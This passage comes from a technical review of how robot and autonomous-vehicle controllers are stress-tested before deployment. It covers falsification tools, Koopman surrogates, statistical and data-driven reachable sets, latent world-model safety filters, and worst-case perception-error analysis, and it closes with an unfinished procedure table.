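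On the real arm, the success rate was 20 to 25 per cent without the monitor and 100 per cent with it, in 50 runs per task. By Lin and Bansal's formula, 50 successes in 50 runs allow a failure rate of up to 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The baseline figures also contain an error, since 25 per cent of 50 runs would be 12.5 runs. But neither point could explain such a large improvement.

The real tests moved the objects no further than the simulated tests had, so they don't show how well the monitor works in new conditions. When Ahmed and Begum moved objects further, the monitor's predictions became unreliable. The simulation also reproduced appearance more accurately than contact, and it had predicted success for 8 per cent of the grasps that failed in reality. A monitor trained on the simulation's labels learns to treat such grasps as safe, and calibrating it on more runs from the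 same simulation would not reveal the mistake.

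## From 2024: systems known only through data

Ahmed and Begum had to learn their robot arm's safety values from simulated runs because no usable equation describes how a sweet slips out of a gripper. Many other testers also have a simulator or a log of past runs, but the equation ẋ = f(x, u) that an HJ solver needs is missing, secret or too complicated to use. They can search the simulator directly for failures, or fit a simpler *surrogate model* to the data and compute its reachable sets.

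### Searching by simulation

Direct search needs a simulator and a score for each run. Testers usually write the requirement in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities over time, such as "the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds". The score, called *robustness*, is the margin by which a run meets the requirement, and is negative if the run violates the requirement. In this example, robustness is the lowest value of 120 − speed during those 20 seconds. If the requirement is to stay out of a failure set, robustness is the lowest value of l along the run, which is the quantity V from the Background. If two conditions must both hold, the score is the smaller of their margins.

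To falsify a requirement, tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo describe the input with a few numbers and search for the values that minimise robustness. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example in which the input to a simulated car consists of the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6, a robustness of 0.4. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, which violates the requirement.

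*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common search method, *simulated annealing*. The program runs the system on a random input, changes the input slightly and runs the system again. If robustness falls, the program keeps the new input. If robustness rises by Δ, it keeps the new input with probability e^(−Δ/T), which lets the search escape local minima. The "temperature" T falls during the search. For Δ = 1, lowering T from 1 to 0.2 reduces the probability from 37 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

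This works best when robustness falls gradually as runs get closer to a failure. For requirements about a car's gear, robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 because gears are whole numbers. The misleading runway marking in the TaxiNet study could cause a similar problem. A run that passes just outside the states where the network mistakes the marking for the centreline may score no worse than any other run, in which case its score wouldn't guide the search towards those states.

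A neural controller also makes each simulation slower. Shi and colleagues cite networks that take 4 to 50 times as long to run as simple linear controllers. Their tool, Synthify, searches for violations using a small program that imitates the network. A violation found this way is useful to a tester only if the real network repeats it. On eight systems, with the same number of trials, Synthify's success rate was 83.5 per cent higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo. It also found a first violation 12.8 times as fast.

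*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure instead of the most severe one. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test an aircraft collision avoidance system. A learning agent chooses the disturbance at every step, such as a gust or a sensor error, much as FREA's attackers choose how to drive. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and it receives a penalty if the run ends without a failure. If sensor errors are independent and normally distributed, an error of k standard deviations lowers the total reward by k²/2. One error of four standard deviations therefore lowers it by 8, while ten errors of one standard deviation lower it by only 5. If both sequences make the robot crash, the agent learns to choose the ten small errors. The accuracy of this ranking depends on how well the tester has estimated the probability of each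 disturbance.

### Language models that propose failing inputs

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the numerical search with a language model. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent attempts. For each attempt, it gives the robustness, the output at several moments, and when the margin was smallest. The model returns one new input, the simulator runs it, and the program adds the result to the next prompt.

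Using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, this tool, called LLM-Falsifier, found a violation of the speed requirement on its first simulation in all ten attempts. Random search found none in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. A possible explanation appears in a smaller model's reasoning log, which includes the line "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

The names in the prompt make a large difference. When the prompt included them and the text of the requirement, the smaller gpt-5-nano always managed to break the speed limit and needed 1.4 simulations on average. When both were removed, it needed 25 and failed in one attempt out of ten. But some successes on the first simulation required little reasoning. In one test of a magnet positioned by a neural network, gpt-5-nano succeeded on the first simulation in every attempt, even without the names or the requirement, so a default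 guess must have been enough. The models may also have learned from published solutions to the car benchmark, which has been public for about a decade. A new robot with unpublished faults would be a fairer test.

A search that needs fewer simulations can still take longer. With gpt-5-mini, each LLM-Falsifier iteration on the car took about 82 seconds. For one requirement, LLM-Falsifier needed 3.3 simulations, compared with 74 for random search. If nearly all of the 82 seconds went to the language model, random search would be faster whenever a simulation takes less than about four seconds. TaxiNet rollouts take six seconds, so a language model could save time there, but only if it could predict from a list of names where the network misreads the runway.

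Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues believe theirs is the first robustness-guided falsifier driven by a language model. However, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) had already described GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5 in a similar loop and entered that year's falsification contest.

### Reachability on a Koopman surrogate

FReaK, a falsification tool from 2024, uses reachability to choose the next simulation. It fits a *Koopman model*, which approximates a nonlinear system by a linear one with more variables, as Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues explain in *Reachability of Koopman Linearized Systems Using Random Fourier Feature Observables* (2022). Take a system whose state changes at each step according to

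x₁⁺ = 0.5·x₁, x₂⁺ = 0.8·x₂ + x₁².

The second equation, x₂⁺ = 0.8·x₂ + x₁², is nonlinear because of the square. If we add a third variable, y = x₁², it follows y⁺ = 0.25·y, and the second equation becomes x₂⁺ = 0.8·x₂ + y. All three equations are now linear and still describe the original system exactly. Most systems have no set of extra variables that makes them exactly linear, so the linear model is only approximate.

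Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, describe FReaK's procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Simulate the real system on a random input.
2. Compute up to 20 extra variables g(x), which are waves of random frequency, and fit matrices A and B so that g(x⁺) ≈ A·g(x) + B·u on the recorded runs.
3. Compute the surrogate's reachable set over all permitted inputs.
4. Find the trajectory in that set with the lowest robustness, and read off the input that produces it.
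5. Simulate the real system on that input. If it violates the requirement, stop. Otherwise, add the run to the data and return to step 2.

Because the surrogate model is linear, reachability tools can compute exactly how each input affects its predictions. For example, the surrogate might predict that the car's speed after 20 seconds is 21 + 0.4·u₁ + 0.6·u₂ − 0.2·b, where the throttle settings u₁ and u₂ go up to 100 and b is the brake. The highest predicted speed is 121, at full throttle and no brake. If the real car reaches only 118, the run is still very close to the limit, and including it in the next fit will make the surrogate more accurate there.

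Step 4 is harder when a requirement contains "or" or "eventually", because the solver must also find which condition to break and when. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) identifies this optimisation as the bottleneck, since the computation it requires can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no choices.

An inaccurate surrogate wastes simulations, but it can't cause a false alarm, because FReaK reports only failures that have occurred in the original simulator. FReaK can still miss a real fault if the surrogate predicts safe behaviour around it, because nothing then directs the solver to try inputs there. The time step can also hide a failure. In the 2025 competition, FReaK's step matched the spacing of the input values, so a 100-second run with ten values had steps of 10 seconds, and a brief violation could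 fall between steps. For these reasons, FReaK can't prove that a system is safe, even though it computes reachable sets.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes FlexiFal, a tool that fits a neural network or a decision tree instead. It also tries each candidate failure on the real system. If the candidate does not cause a failure there, the neural-network version adds a constraint that keeps the search from proposing it again.

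### How many simulations each method needs

Each tool in the 2025 competition made ten attempts per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table gives the number of successful attempts and, after the semicolon, the mean number of simulations in those attempts. ForeSee is a direct search tool that avoids comparing margins in different units. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran LLM-Falsifier separately, with at most 100 simulations per attempt.

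| Requirement | Random search | ForeSee | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 5; 406 | 10; 4.8 | 10; 1.0 |
| Car: no early shift out of first gear | 1; 923 | 10; 15 | 10; 8.7 | 0 |
| Car: speed limit at low engine speed | 10; 251 | 10; 172 | 10; 6.2 | 10; 4.7 |
| Magnet with neural controller | 10; 39 | 10; 115 | 10; 2.0 | 1; 97 |
| Line of five cars, gap requirement CC4 | 0 | 7; 477 | 10; 177 | 5; 59 |
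| Line of five cars, gap requirement CC5 | 10; 29 | 10; 69 | 10; 48 | 10; 17 |
| Steam condenser with neural controller | not tested | 0 | 10; 45 | 0 |

FReaK was the best of the 2025 tools on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared. LLM-Falsifier matched or beat all of the 2025 tools on 14. It did worst where little can be inferred from the names about what to do, as with the condenser, or where robustness changes in jumps, as with the gears. FReaK was the only tool to find a violation of the condenser requirement, which is encouraging for tests of learned controllers.

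The means leave out unsuccessful attempts, so they make tools that often fail look better. Counting the 500 simulations from its five failed attempts on CC4, LLM-Falsifier used about 159 simulations per violation found, close to FReaK's 177. On CC5, random search had a lower mean than FReaK but a higher median (14 versus 10), so a few long attempts must have raised FReaK's mean.

FReaK didn't enter in 2026. A new entrant, CRLFal, trains an agent by reinforcement learning and rewards it at each step for behaviour that contributes to a violation. It broke both the speed and first-gear requirements in all ten attempts, averaging 31 simulations for speed and 41 for first gear. Khandait and colleagues note that it ran only on a more restricted form of input, so its figures aren't directly comparable with FReaK's.

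None of the systems in the table uses a camera. A linear model fitted to a few TaxiNet runs would describe how the aircraft usually steers but couldn't predict an error at a runway marking none of those runs had passed. FReaK's advantage may therefore be much smaller for faults confined to a few metres of runway.

### Statistical reachable sets

Most falsifiers stop at the first failure and don't measure how common failures are. Part-X, an option in PSY-TaLiRo, is an exception. It divides the input space into regions and gives probabilistic guarantees about where violations occur. Another approach computes a reachable set that contains a new run with a stated probability.

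Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, train a neural network on simulated runs to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state. They then use NNV, the star-set tool, to enclose every trajectory the network can predict from a given set of starting states. This enclosure covers only the network's predictions, so they widen it to allow for the network's errors.

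The widening uses conformal prediction, the method that set the alarm threshold for the TaxiNet monitor. For each of m new runs, Hashemi and colleagues compute the score

R = max over j of αⱼ·|errorⱼ|,

where j runs over every state variable at every time step and the weights αⱼ put the errors on a common scale. For a confidence of 1 − ε, they take the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score, R*, by the same ranking rule as the monitor. With probability at least 1 − ε, a new run then stays within R*/αⱼ of the prediction in every variable at every step, and they widen the set by that amount.

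Taking a single maximum requires much less data. Hashemi and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter with a neural controller, 12 state variables and 100 time steps, so each run has 1,200 errors. An earlier method bounded each error separately and would have needed at least 24 million runs for 99.99 per cent confidence. Their method used 20,000 runs, plus another 42,000 to train and adjust the surrogate.

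This guarantee holds even when the surrogate is poor, but large surrogate errors make R* large and the set wide, so false alarms become more likely. Like Lin and Bansal's bound, the guarantee covers random starts taken together, so the failures could all occur at the same few starting states.

The guarantee also assumes that the real robot behaves like the simulator. To relax this assumption, Hashemi and colleagues let the user specify the *total variation distance* τ, the largest difference between any event's probability in simulation and in reality. They replace the 1 − ε quantile of the scores with roughly the 1 − ε + τ quantile. For a confidence of 80 per cent with τ = 0.15, they use the 95th percentile. If τ is as large as ε, no set of finite width satisfies the formula, so a 99 per cent guarantee is impossible once τ reaches 0.01.

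To test the correction, they made the noise stronger in the "real" quadcopter than in the simulator. In the table, "within the bound" means the surrogate's error on a shifted run stayed below R*. The oscillator is an unstable system with two state variables.

| System | Promised confidence | Within the bound, corrected | Within the bound, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, τ = 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
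| Quadcopter, τ = 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator, τ = 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the correction, all three bounds fell short of the guarantee. The quadcopter's final sets still contained all 10,000 test runs because the star-set computation had made them wider than necessary. The oscillator's set had no such extra width and contained only 56.5 per cent of the runs.

Choosing τ is difficult in practice. Hashemi and colleagues estimated it from 300,000 trajectories, which would take about three weeks to run at six seconds each. A team with that many real runs could calibrate on them directly and wouldn't need τ. Even 3,000 real runs would be enough for Lin and Bansal's bound on the failure rate, which requires no surrogate. The statistical set has an advantage over that bound if the requirement changes. For example, a tester can check whether a new obstacle overlaps the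 existing set without running the robot again.

### Sets that contain every model consistent with the data

In applications where even a small probability of error is unacceptable, a tester can keep every model consistent with the data and compute all the states the system could reach under any of them. Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026) develop this approach for linear and polynomial systems in *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*.

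Suppose a robot's position follows x⁺ = a·x + w, where a is unknown and the noise w is always between −0.1 and 0.1. In one recorded step the robot moves from 1 to 0.6, so a lies between 0.5 and 0.7. In another it moves from 2 to 1.1, so a lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Both must hold, so a lies between 0.5 and 0.6. More measurements can narrow this range but never widen it. With a in this range, a robot that starts anywhere between 1 and 2 will next be between 0.4 and 1.3.

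With several state variables, a becomes a matrix, and the tool has to multiply a set of matrices by a set of states. Older methods used zonotopes, but the product of two zonotopes generally isn't a zonotope, so each step had to enclose the result in a larger shape. Zhang and colleagues use sets described by polynomials with constraints, which can represent the product exactly. These sets can also be nonconvex, for example when the robot may start on either side of an obstacle. They point out that "exact" refers to these set operations. The computed reachable set is still larger than the true one because it covers every model consistent with the data.

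The guarantee depends on the noise bound being correct. In the example, if the noise can reach 0.2, the true value of a might be 0.45, with noise of 0.15 in the first step and 0.2 in the second. The computed range of 0.5 to 0.6 would then exclude the true value, and the robot could move from 1 to 0.25, outside the supposedly guaranteed set. A tester would notice the mistake only if later measurements left no value of a that fit all the data.

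The type of model also matters. A wheeled robot's physics may be close to polynomial, but a camera-driven controller isn't. A tester could apply the method to the physics alone and let the controller choose any permitted action, but the resulting set would include many motions the real controller never makes.

### World models learned from video

For a robot arm that handles a soft bag, even the choice of state variables is unclear. A *world model* removes the need to choose them. It is a neural network, trained on recorded images and actions, that compresses the camera's view into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z. It also predicts the next latent state, F(z, a), if the robot takes action a.

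Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute a value function over these latent states. A spill has no obvious distance formula, so they train a *failure classifier* on images labelled as safe or failed. Its output, l(z), is negative for failures and takes the place of the distance to the failure set. The value function then satisfies

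V(z) = (1 − γ)·l(z) + γ·min{ l(z), max over a of V(F(z, a)) },

where γ is slightly below 1. FREA learns from nearly the same relation, but only from actions that some driver took. A world model can predict the result of actions that nobody recorded, although its predictions become less reliable the further those actions are from its training data.

Where V is negative, the model predicts that no action can prevent the failure. Nakamura and colleagues use V as a filter. If a proposed action would bring the robot too close to that region, the filter replaces it with a safer one. They tested it in simulation and on a real arm, where it stopped a human operator from spilling the contents of a bag. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy's Jenga filter works the same way but also treats unfamiliar situations as failures.

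In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train one filter for several robots. The filter is meant for policies such as *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many of these policies specify only how the hand should move. Two arms with different link lengths will bend their elbows differently to follow the same hand movement, so one may hit an obstacle that the other misses.

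CrossSafe takes its latent state from the frozen image and robot encoders of HoloBrain-0, an existing manipulation model. These encoders work from a single observation and don't explicitly record how fast each part of the arm is moving. Tabbara and colleagues added those speeds because two arms in the same position can have different futures if one is moving towards an obstacle. The network learns V from recorded transitions, without a world model to predict the next state.

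The filter was trained on four two-armed robots in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator and tested on a fifth, with each robot left out in turn. Across five tasks, it reduced collisions on the robots left out of training, and training on four robots worked better than training on one.

### From blocking actions to finding failures

Both value functions take the maximum over actions, so they approximate the feasible region. A tester can use them to judge whether a failure was avoidable, but they don't show where a particular policy π will fail. For that, the policy's own action has to replace the maximum:

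V_π(z) = min{ l(z), V_π(F(z, π(z))) }.

States with a negative V_π and a positive V are candidates for avoidable failures, as with the two TaxiNet tubes. For a VLA policy, z would also have to include the written instruction. Many such policies plan several movements at a time, and for those z would also need to include the planned movements still to come.

Ahmed and Begum came close to this with the robot arm, because the value their network learned to predict is a sampled version of V_π. They used hand-designed scores instead of a learned failure classifier, and a reconstructed scene instead of a world model. They also used the result mainly to correct the controller's actions, although they had already found many failures in their simulated runs.

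A filter's log is another source of test cases, because each intervention records an action the policy proposed and the filter classified as unsafe. The logged cases need checking, because a filter that intervenes as often as Seo and colleagues' filter may also block many harmless actions.

The alternative is to run the policy inside a video world simulator. The simulator generates the next images after each action, the policy responds to them, and a person or another network judges the outcome. A person can see in the video that the gripper missed the handle, which they couldn't tell from a list of latent numbers alone. However, each video covers a single run, whereas a trained V_π could rank every image in a large archive of robot recordings in one pass. The tester could then try the lowest-ranked situations on the real robot. StressDream steers the generated video towards plausible accidents,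 so the tester needs fewer runs to find one.

Both methods can miss a failure when a world model falsely predicts success, the error that *World Models Dream of Success* examined. If the model wrongly predicts that a loose grasp will hold, V_π will mark the grasp as safe, and a video from the same model will show the object rising with the gripper.

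## From 2025: the worst perception error a robot can survive

Most methods so far for testing camera-driven robots need a source of images, such as a flight simulator or an image generator, and their results apply only to scenes the source can produce. In November 2025, Lin and colleagues introduced RoVer-CoRe, which applies HJ reachability without images. Chakraborty and Bansal had asked where TaxiNet fails on a particular runway in a particular simulator, whereas RoVer-CoRe computes where the aircraft could fail if TaxiNet's estimates were as wrong as a stated bound allows.

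The answer holds for any perception network whose errors stay within the bound, including one not yet trained. Perception contracts make the same kind of assumption. RoVer-CoRe adds an HJ solver, which finds all the unsafe starting states on a grid and, for simple controllers, the errors that lead to failure from each.

### Perception error as the opponent

Let e be the perception error, so that the controller receives the estimate x̂ = x + e instead of the true state x. The tester sets a maximum error ē for each variable. A large enough ē covers any error, but it may also make every state look unsafe.

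The controller under test is fixed, so its action is π(x + e). Once the controller and the estimator are part of the closed-loop system, the only free inputs are the disturbance d and the error e. Both act as the adversary:

H = min over d and e of ∇V·f(x, π(x + e), d).

The two-player equation from the Background also has a maximum over the control u. This assumes the controller knows the true state, which a robot with faulty perception does not. Fixing the controller removes the maximum, so existing solvers can handle the problem. Finding the best controller for a robot that has only estimates of its state is a different game, which Lin and colleagues leave to future work.

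The solver still has to find the worst error at every grid node. For the TaxiNet steering law, a formula gives it exactly. With angles in radians, the law is

u = tan(a·(p + e_p) + b·(θ + e_θ)), with a = −0.013 and b = −0.44.

Let β be the slope of V along the heading θ. The errors affect H only through the product β·u, and the tangent rises steadily as the expression in brackets increases, so the worst errors are always at the limits:

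e_p = −sign(β·a)·ē_p, e_θ = −sign(β·b)·ē_θ.

Lin and colleagues print "sin" instead of "sign", which would make the worst error nearly zero wherever β is small. For example, if an aircraft is 8 m to the right of the centreline, with right as the positive direction, turning further right lowers V, so β and both worst errors are negative. The aircraft appears to be closer to the centreline and pointing less far to the right than it is, so it turns back too gently.

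A neural controller has no such formula. For these, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output. At each state x, it encloses every command the controller could give under a permitted error in a range U(x). The solver then lets the adversary choose any command in that range:

H ≥ min over d, and over u in U(x), of ∇V·f(x, u, d).

Using the right-hand side in place of H can only lower V, so the tube may be too large but doesn't leave out unsafe states. The substitution is exact if the controller gives a single command that enters the dynamics linearly, such as a rate of turn, and the bounds on it are exact, because the worst command is then at one end of the range and some permitted error produces it. With two commands, the range also includes combinations that the controller may never give, such as full left and full braking.

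The network that α,β-CROWN analyses is the controller, which reads a few estimated numbers. The camera network enters the proof only through ē.

### Taxiing with the worst errors

To choose ē for TaxiNet, Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on a test set of X-Plane images. The *coverage* of a bound is the share of observed errors within it. They computed tubes for a range of coverages over a 20-second horizon. An aircraft that starts on the centreline pointing straight ahead provably stays on the runway for bounds with coverage up to 0.9968.

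A short calculation shows which errors set this limit. Under a constant error, the aircraft settles where the steering command is zero. If both errors push it the same way, that is at a distance of

ē_p + (b/a)·ē_θ

from the centreline. With these gains, b/a is 34 m per radian, or 0.59 m per degree. Errors of 4 m and 5 degrees leave the aircraft about 7 m from the centreline, while errors of 4 m and 11 degrees take it off the runway. Errors that change direction during the run do hardly any more damage, because these gains damp the aircraft's swings strongly.

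Lin and colleagues then varied the two gains at a coverage of 0.997. The original controller is unsafe at that coverage, but some other pairs of gains keep the aircraft on the runway. If the cross-track gain a is too strong, the aircraft overcorrects when it misjudges its position. If the heading gain b is too strong, the aircraft drifts off the runway while its estimates show it as aligned. This drift is consistent with the formula, in which a larger b/a multiplies the effect of a heading error.

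The redesign is quick, since each tube takes two seconds or less to compute. The reported gain in coverage is small, from 0.9968 to 0.997, but a small increase in coverage can mean a much larger error when the largest errors are rare.

The bound, the steering law and the failure set are the same at every point on the runway. The tube is therefore identical at 110 m and 200 m, and a grid without the downtrack position would have given the same answer. The result doesn't depend on the simulator's scenery, but the tester can't learn from it that a marking at 110 m misleads the network.

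### What a coverage of 0.9968 means

The coverage of 0.9968 applies to single images, so it does not mean that a run has a 99.68 per cent chance of being safe. TaxiNet processes about 33 images a second, according to Chakraborty and colleagues, so a 20-second run has about 660. If 0.32 per cent of images exceed the bound, independently, an average run contains about two such images. Only 12 per cent of runs contain none, and the proof covers only those runs. To cover 95 per cent of runs, the bound would need a coverage of about 0.99992.

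An image outside the bound does not always cause a failure. If TaxiNet misplaces the aircraft by 20 m in a single image, the steering law adds a turn of 15 degrees per second for 1/33 of a second, which changes the heading by about half a degree. If the same error lasts a full second, the heading can change by about 15 degrees, and the aircraft then drifts sideways at 1.3 m/s.

Errors that last across several images are more realistic than isolated ones. The aircraft moves only 15 cm between images, so successive views look almost the same, and a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. If the excessive errors, which affect 0.32 per cent of images, came in one-second bursts, there would be one burst in about 16 runs. Far more runs would stay within the bound than if the errors were isolated, but the runs with a burst would be more dangerous.

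The excessive errors could also all come from one place. A 10 m stretch, limited to a twentieth of the possible combinations of heading and position across the runway, contains about 0.33 per cent of the states on the 150 m grid. If TaxiNet failed only there, the coverage would still be about 0.997, but any aircraft that took that path would receive bad estimates for two seconds. The marking at 110 m shows that such places exist.

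### A rover in the dark

The second case study is a lunar rover, based on NASA's *Endurance* concept for long drives through the night. The rover estimates its movement from successive camera images, and its errors grow in the dark. Lin and colleagues let the error bound grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction and by 0.02 radians per second in heading. After five seconds without light, the rover's position estimate may be off by half a metre in each direction and its heading by about 6 degrees. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

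They tested two controllers that steer the rover around obstacles at 1 m/s. One is a model predictive controller whose commands are stored on a grid, so a program can find the worst error by checking them. The other is a neural network trained to imitate the first. Computing the command bounds on a grid of 100 million nodes, with time as one of its dimensions, took about 30 minutes, and solving the equation took 20 seconds.

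The neural controller's tubes were consistently larger. Lin and colleagues attribute this to both imperfect imitation and loose bounds from α,β-CROWN, so the difference in size overstates how much worse the network drives. A tester could look for real failures among the extra states by simulating the network with errors chosen to push the rover towards an obstacle.

For the predictive controller, they also compared the tube with random testing. From each grid state, they ran 10,000 rollouts with randomly drawn errors and recorded the closest approach to an obstacle. The results settled after the first 1,000 rollouts, but random testing still missed many unsafe states. RoVer-CoRe produced error sequences that led to collisions from several of the missed states, so those states weren't false alarms.

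Random errors tend to cancel, but a collision may require them to stay on the same side for several seconds. If a rollout draws a new error at every step and a collision needs 20 errors in a row on the same side, the chance is about one in a million, and 10,000 rollouts would find the collision about 1 per cent of the time. An estimate that has stopped changing is therefore weak evidence that no failures remain.

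A baseline that held each of the three errors at its positive or negative limit would probably have done better. It takes only eight rollouts per state, and on the taxiing task constant errors come close to the worst case. Constant errors also resemble real odometry errors, which build up slowly and persist. The HJ adversary can instantly switch an error from half a metre left to half a metre right, which makes some of the computed failures unrealistic.

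Lin and colleagues used the tubes to decide when the rover should turn on its lights. They computed the tube for perfect estimates, which contains the states from which the rover would crash even with the lights on. They then treated that tube as the failure set and computed how long the rover can drive in the dark from each state before the growing errors could push it into the tube. The rover can look up this time while its lights are on and its position estimate is accurate. In simulated runs with worst-case errors, a policy based on these times prevented the earlier collisions and still let the rover drive in the dark for long periods. It turned the lights on slightly earlier for the neural controller. The safety guarantee holds only if the headlights remove the error completely.

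### A measured comparison with NNV

Set-propagation tools can also treat perception error as a bounded unknown. Lin and colleagues compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a tool based on star sets, on a simpler rover task with one round obstacle and a small ReLU controller. Position errors could reach half a metre in each direction, and heading errors could reach 0.1 radians. NNV computed its tube by running the dynamics backwards in time from the obstacle. The volumes below combine area and heading.

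| Horizon | RoVer-CoRe (m²·rad) | NNV (m²·rad) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the rising ratio to the over-approximation that NNV adds at every step. But both volumes include the obstacle itself, which accounts for about 20 m²·rad. Without it, NNV's tube is 3.6 to 4.1 times as large at every horizon, with no upward trend. The published ratios therefore understate the difference in false alarms, but the table doesn't show that the difference grows with time.

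NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on one graphics card. The hardware is too different for these times to show which method is more efficient. NNV ran in a fast setting that replaces the set with a box after each step. A tighter setting reduced the ratio at one second from 2.38 to 2.04 but became impractical beyond one second.

NNV's larger tube has a stronger guarantee because it accounts for every state between the grid nodes. RoVer-CoRe computes the controller's bounds only at the nodes, and a grid solver's error can make the tube too large or too small. The comparison is also weak evidence about the best set-based tools, since CORA and CROWN-Reach handled cases in the yearly competition that NNV could not.

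### Error bounds that depend on the state

The opposite criticism of worst-case analysis is that real errors depend on the scene and rarely take the values that would harm the robot most. TaxiNet's largest errors occur near the runway's edges, so a single bound large enough to cover them is far too large for an aircraft in the middle of the runway.

In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into regions and bound the perception error separately in each. They run the closed-loop system many times and record the largest error in each region on each run. Conformal prediction, the ranking method used to set the TaxiNet monitor's threshold, turns each region's maxima into a bound. If the accepted risk for the whole run is 5 per cent and there are seven regions, each region gets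 a seventh of that risk. The chance that at least one bound fails during a run is then at most the sum of the seven risks, or 5 per cent.

This also solves the problem with counting single images. The confidence level applies to whole runs, and errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, because only the largest error in each run is used.

Waite and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. A network estimates the car's position on the 1.8-unit track from blurred images, and the controller receives the true speed. They computed forward reachable sets with Verisig for 90 steps at 95 per cent confidence.

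| Error bound | Widest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound everywhere | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| A different bound at each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With one bound everywhere, the car could be almost anywhere along half the track. Using seven regions with optimised borders narrowed this range by a factor of eight. The border search gives more weight to regions the car visits often and to errors early in a run, which have more time to grow. The computation takes longer with regions because a reachable set that crosses a border has to be split and each part analysed separately.

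Geng, Waite and colleagues found a smaller advantage for regions in a December 2025 follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They tuned the time-based bounds better, which reduced the widest set from those bounds to 0.177. Regions still gave 0.115, but took 256 hours instead of 48. They also tested a model of a small racing car that uses laser scans to take a corner. The best total set size was almost the same with both kinds of bound, 2.46 against 2.47 m², even though the car's errors are largest near the corner, which should favor regions. The proven distance from the wall rose only from 20 to 21 cm. This car always steers fully left or fully right, and switching between the two caused most of the splitting.

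Geng and colleagues also criticise the HJ study by Chakraborty and Bansal for relying on a manually chosen noise bound, but that study used no noise bound, because it sampled the controller's actions directly. The criticism fits RoVer-CoRe better, because there the tester chooses the coverage.

A tester could combine the two approaches by replacing ē with a bound ē(x) that varies by region. This would not require splitting any sets, because an HJ solver needs the error bound only at each node. For TaxiNet, the downtrack position would matter again, and the marking at 110 m would reappear in the tube as a region with large errors. However, the calibration runs must come from the controller under test. If engineers change the steering gains, the aircraft visits different states, and they have to record new runs.

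Other work makes the bound depend on the robot's current uncertainty. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) adds the estimator's own uncertainty to the state, so the failure set grows and shrinks with it. In simulation, the resulting safety filter nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when a filter treated the estimate as the truth, and it was less cautious than equally safe filters with added padding. The larger state makes the problem harder to compute. Three uncertain variables need six more numbers to describe their joint uncertainty, so the paper uses DeepReach instead of a grid. The guarantee holds at each instant, not for the whole run, and it assumes that the estimator's reported uncertainty is correct, whereas a camera network can misread a marking with full confidence.

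*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) obtains the error bound by conformal prediction, so it doesn't need such a report. It builds the bound into an HJ-based safety filter with a probabilistic guarantee over a finite horizon. Rober and Rose's GUARDIAN framework computes the bound while the robot is running. A network verifier finds all the state estimates that small changes to the current observation could produce, and a modified HJ filter protects against them. GUARDIAN targets noise and deliberate tampering, not markings that mislead the network in an unaltered image.

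All the measured bounds depend on where the data came from. Waite and colleagues calibrated and tested on separate simulated runs with the same kind of blur, and left the move from simulation to a deployed robot for future work. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses that move. It builds a model of perception from sample runs, proves a safety guarantee for that model, then uses data from the deployment setting to check whether the guarantee still holds there.

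## What a reachability stress test can show before deployment, as of 2026

A team preparing a robot for release can combine the methods above into one procedure. The table lists the steps and what the team should record at each, so that a second team can repeat the test or find where it went wrong.

| Step | What the tester does | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
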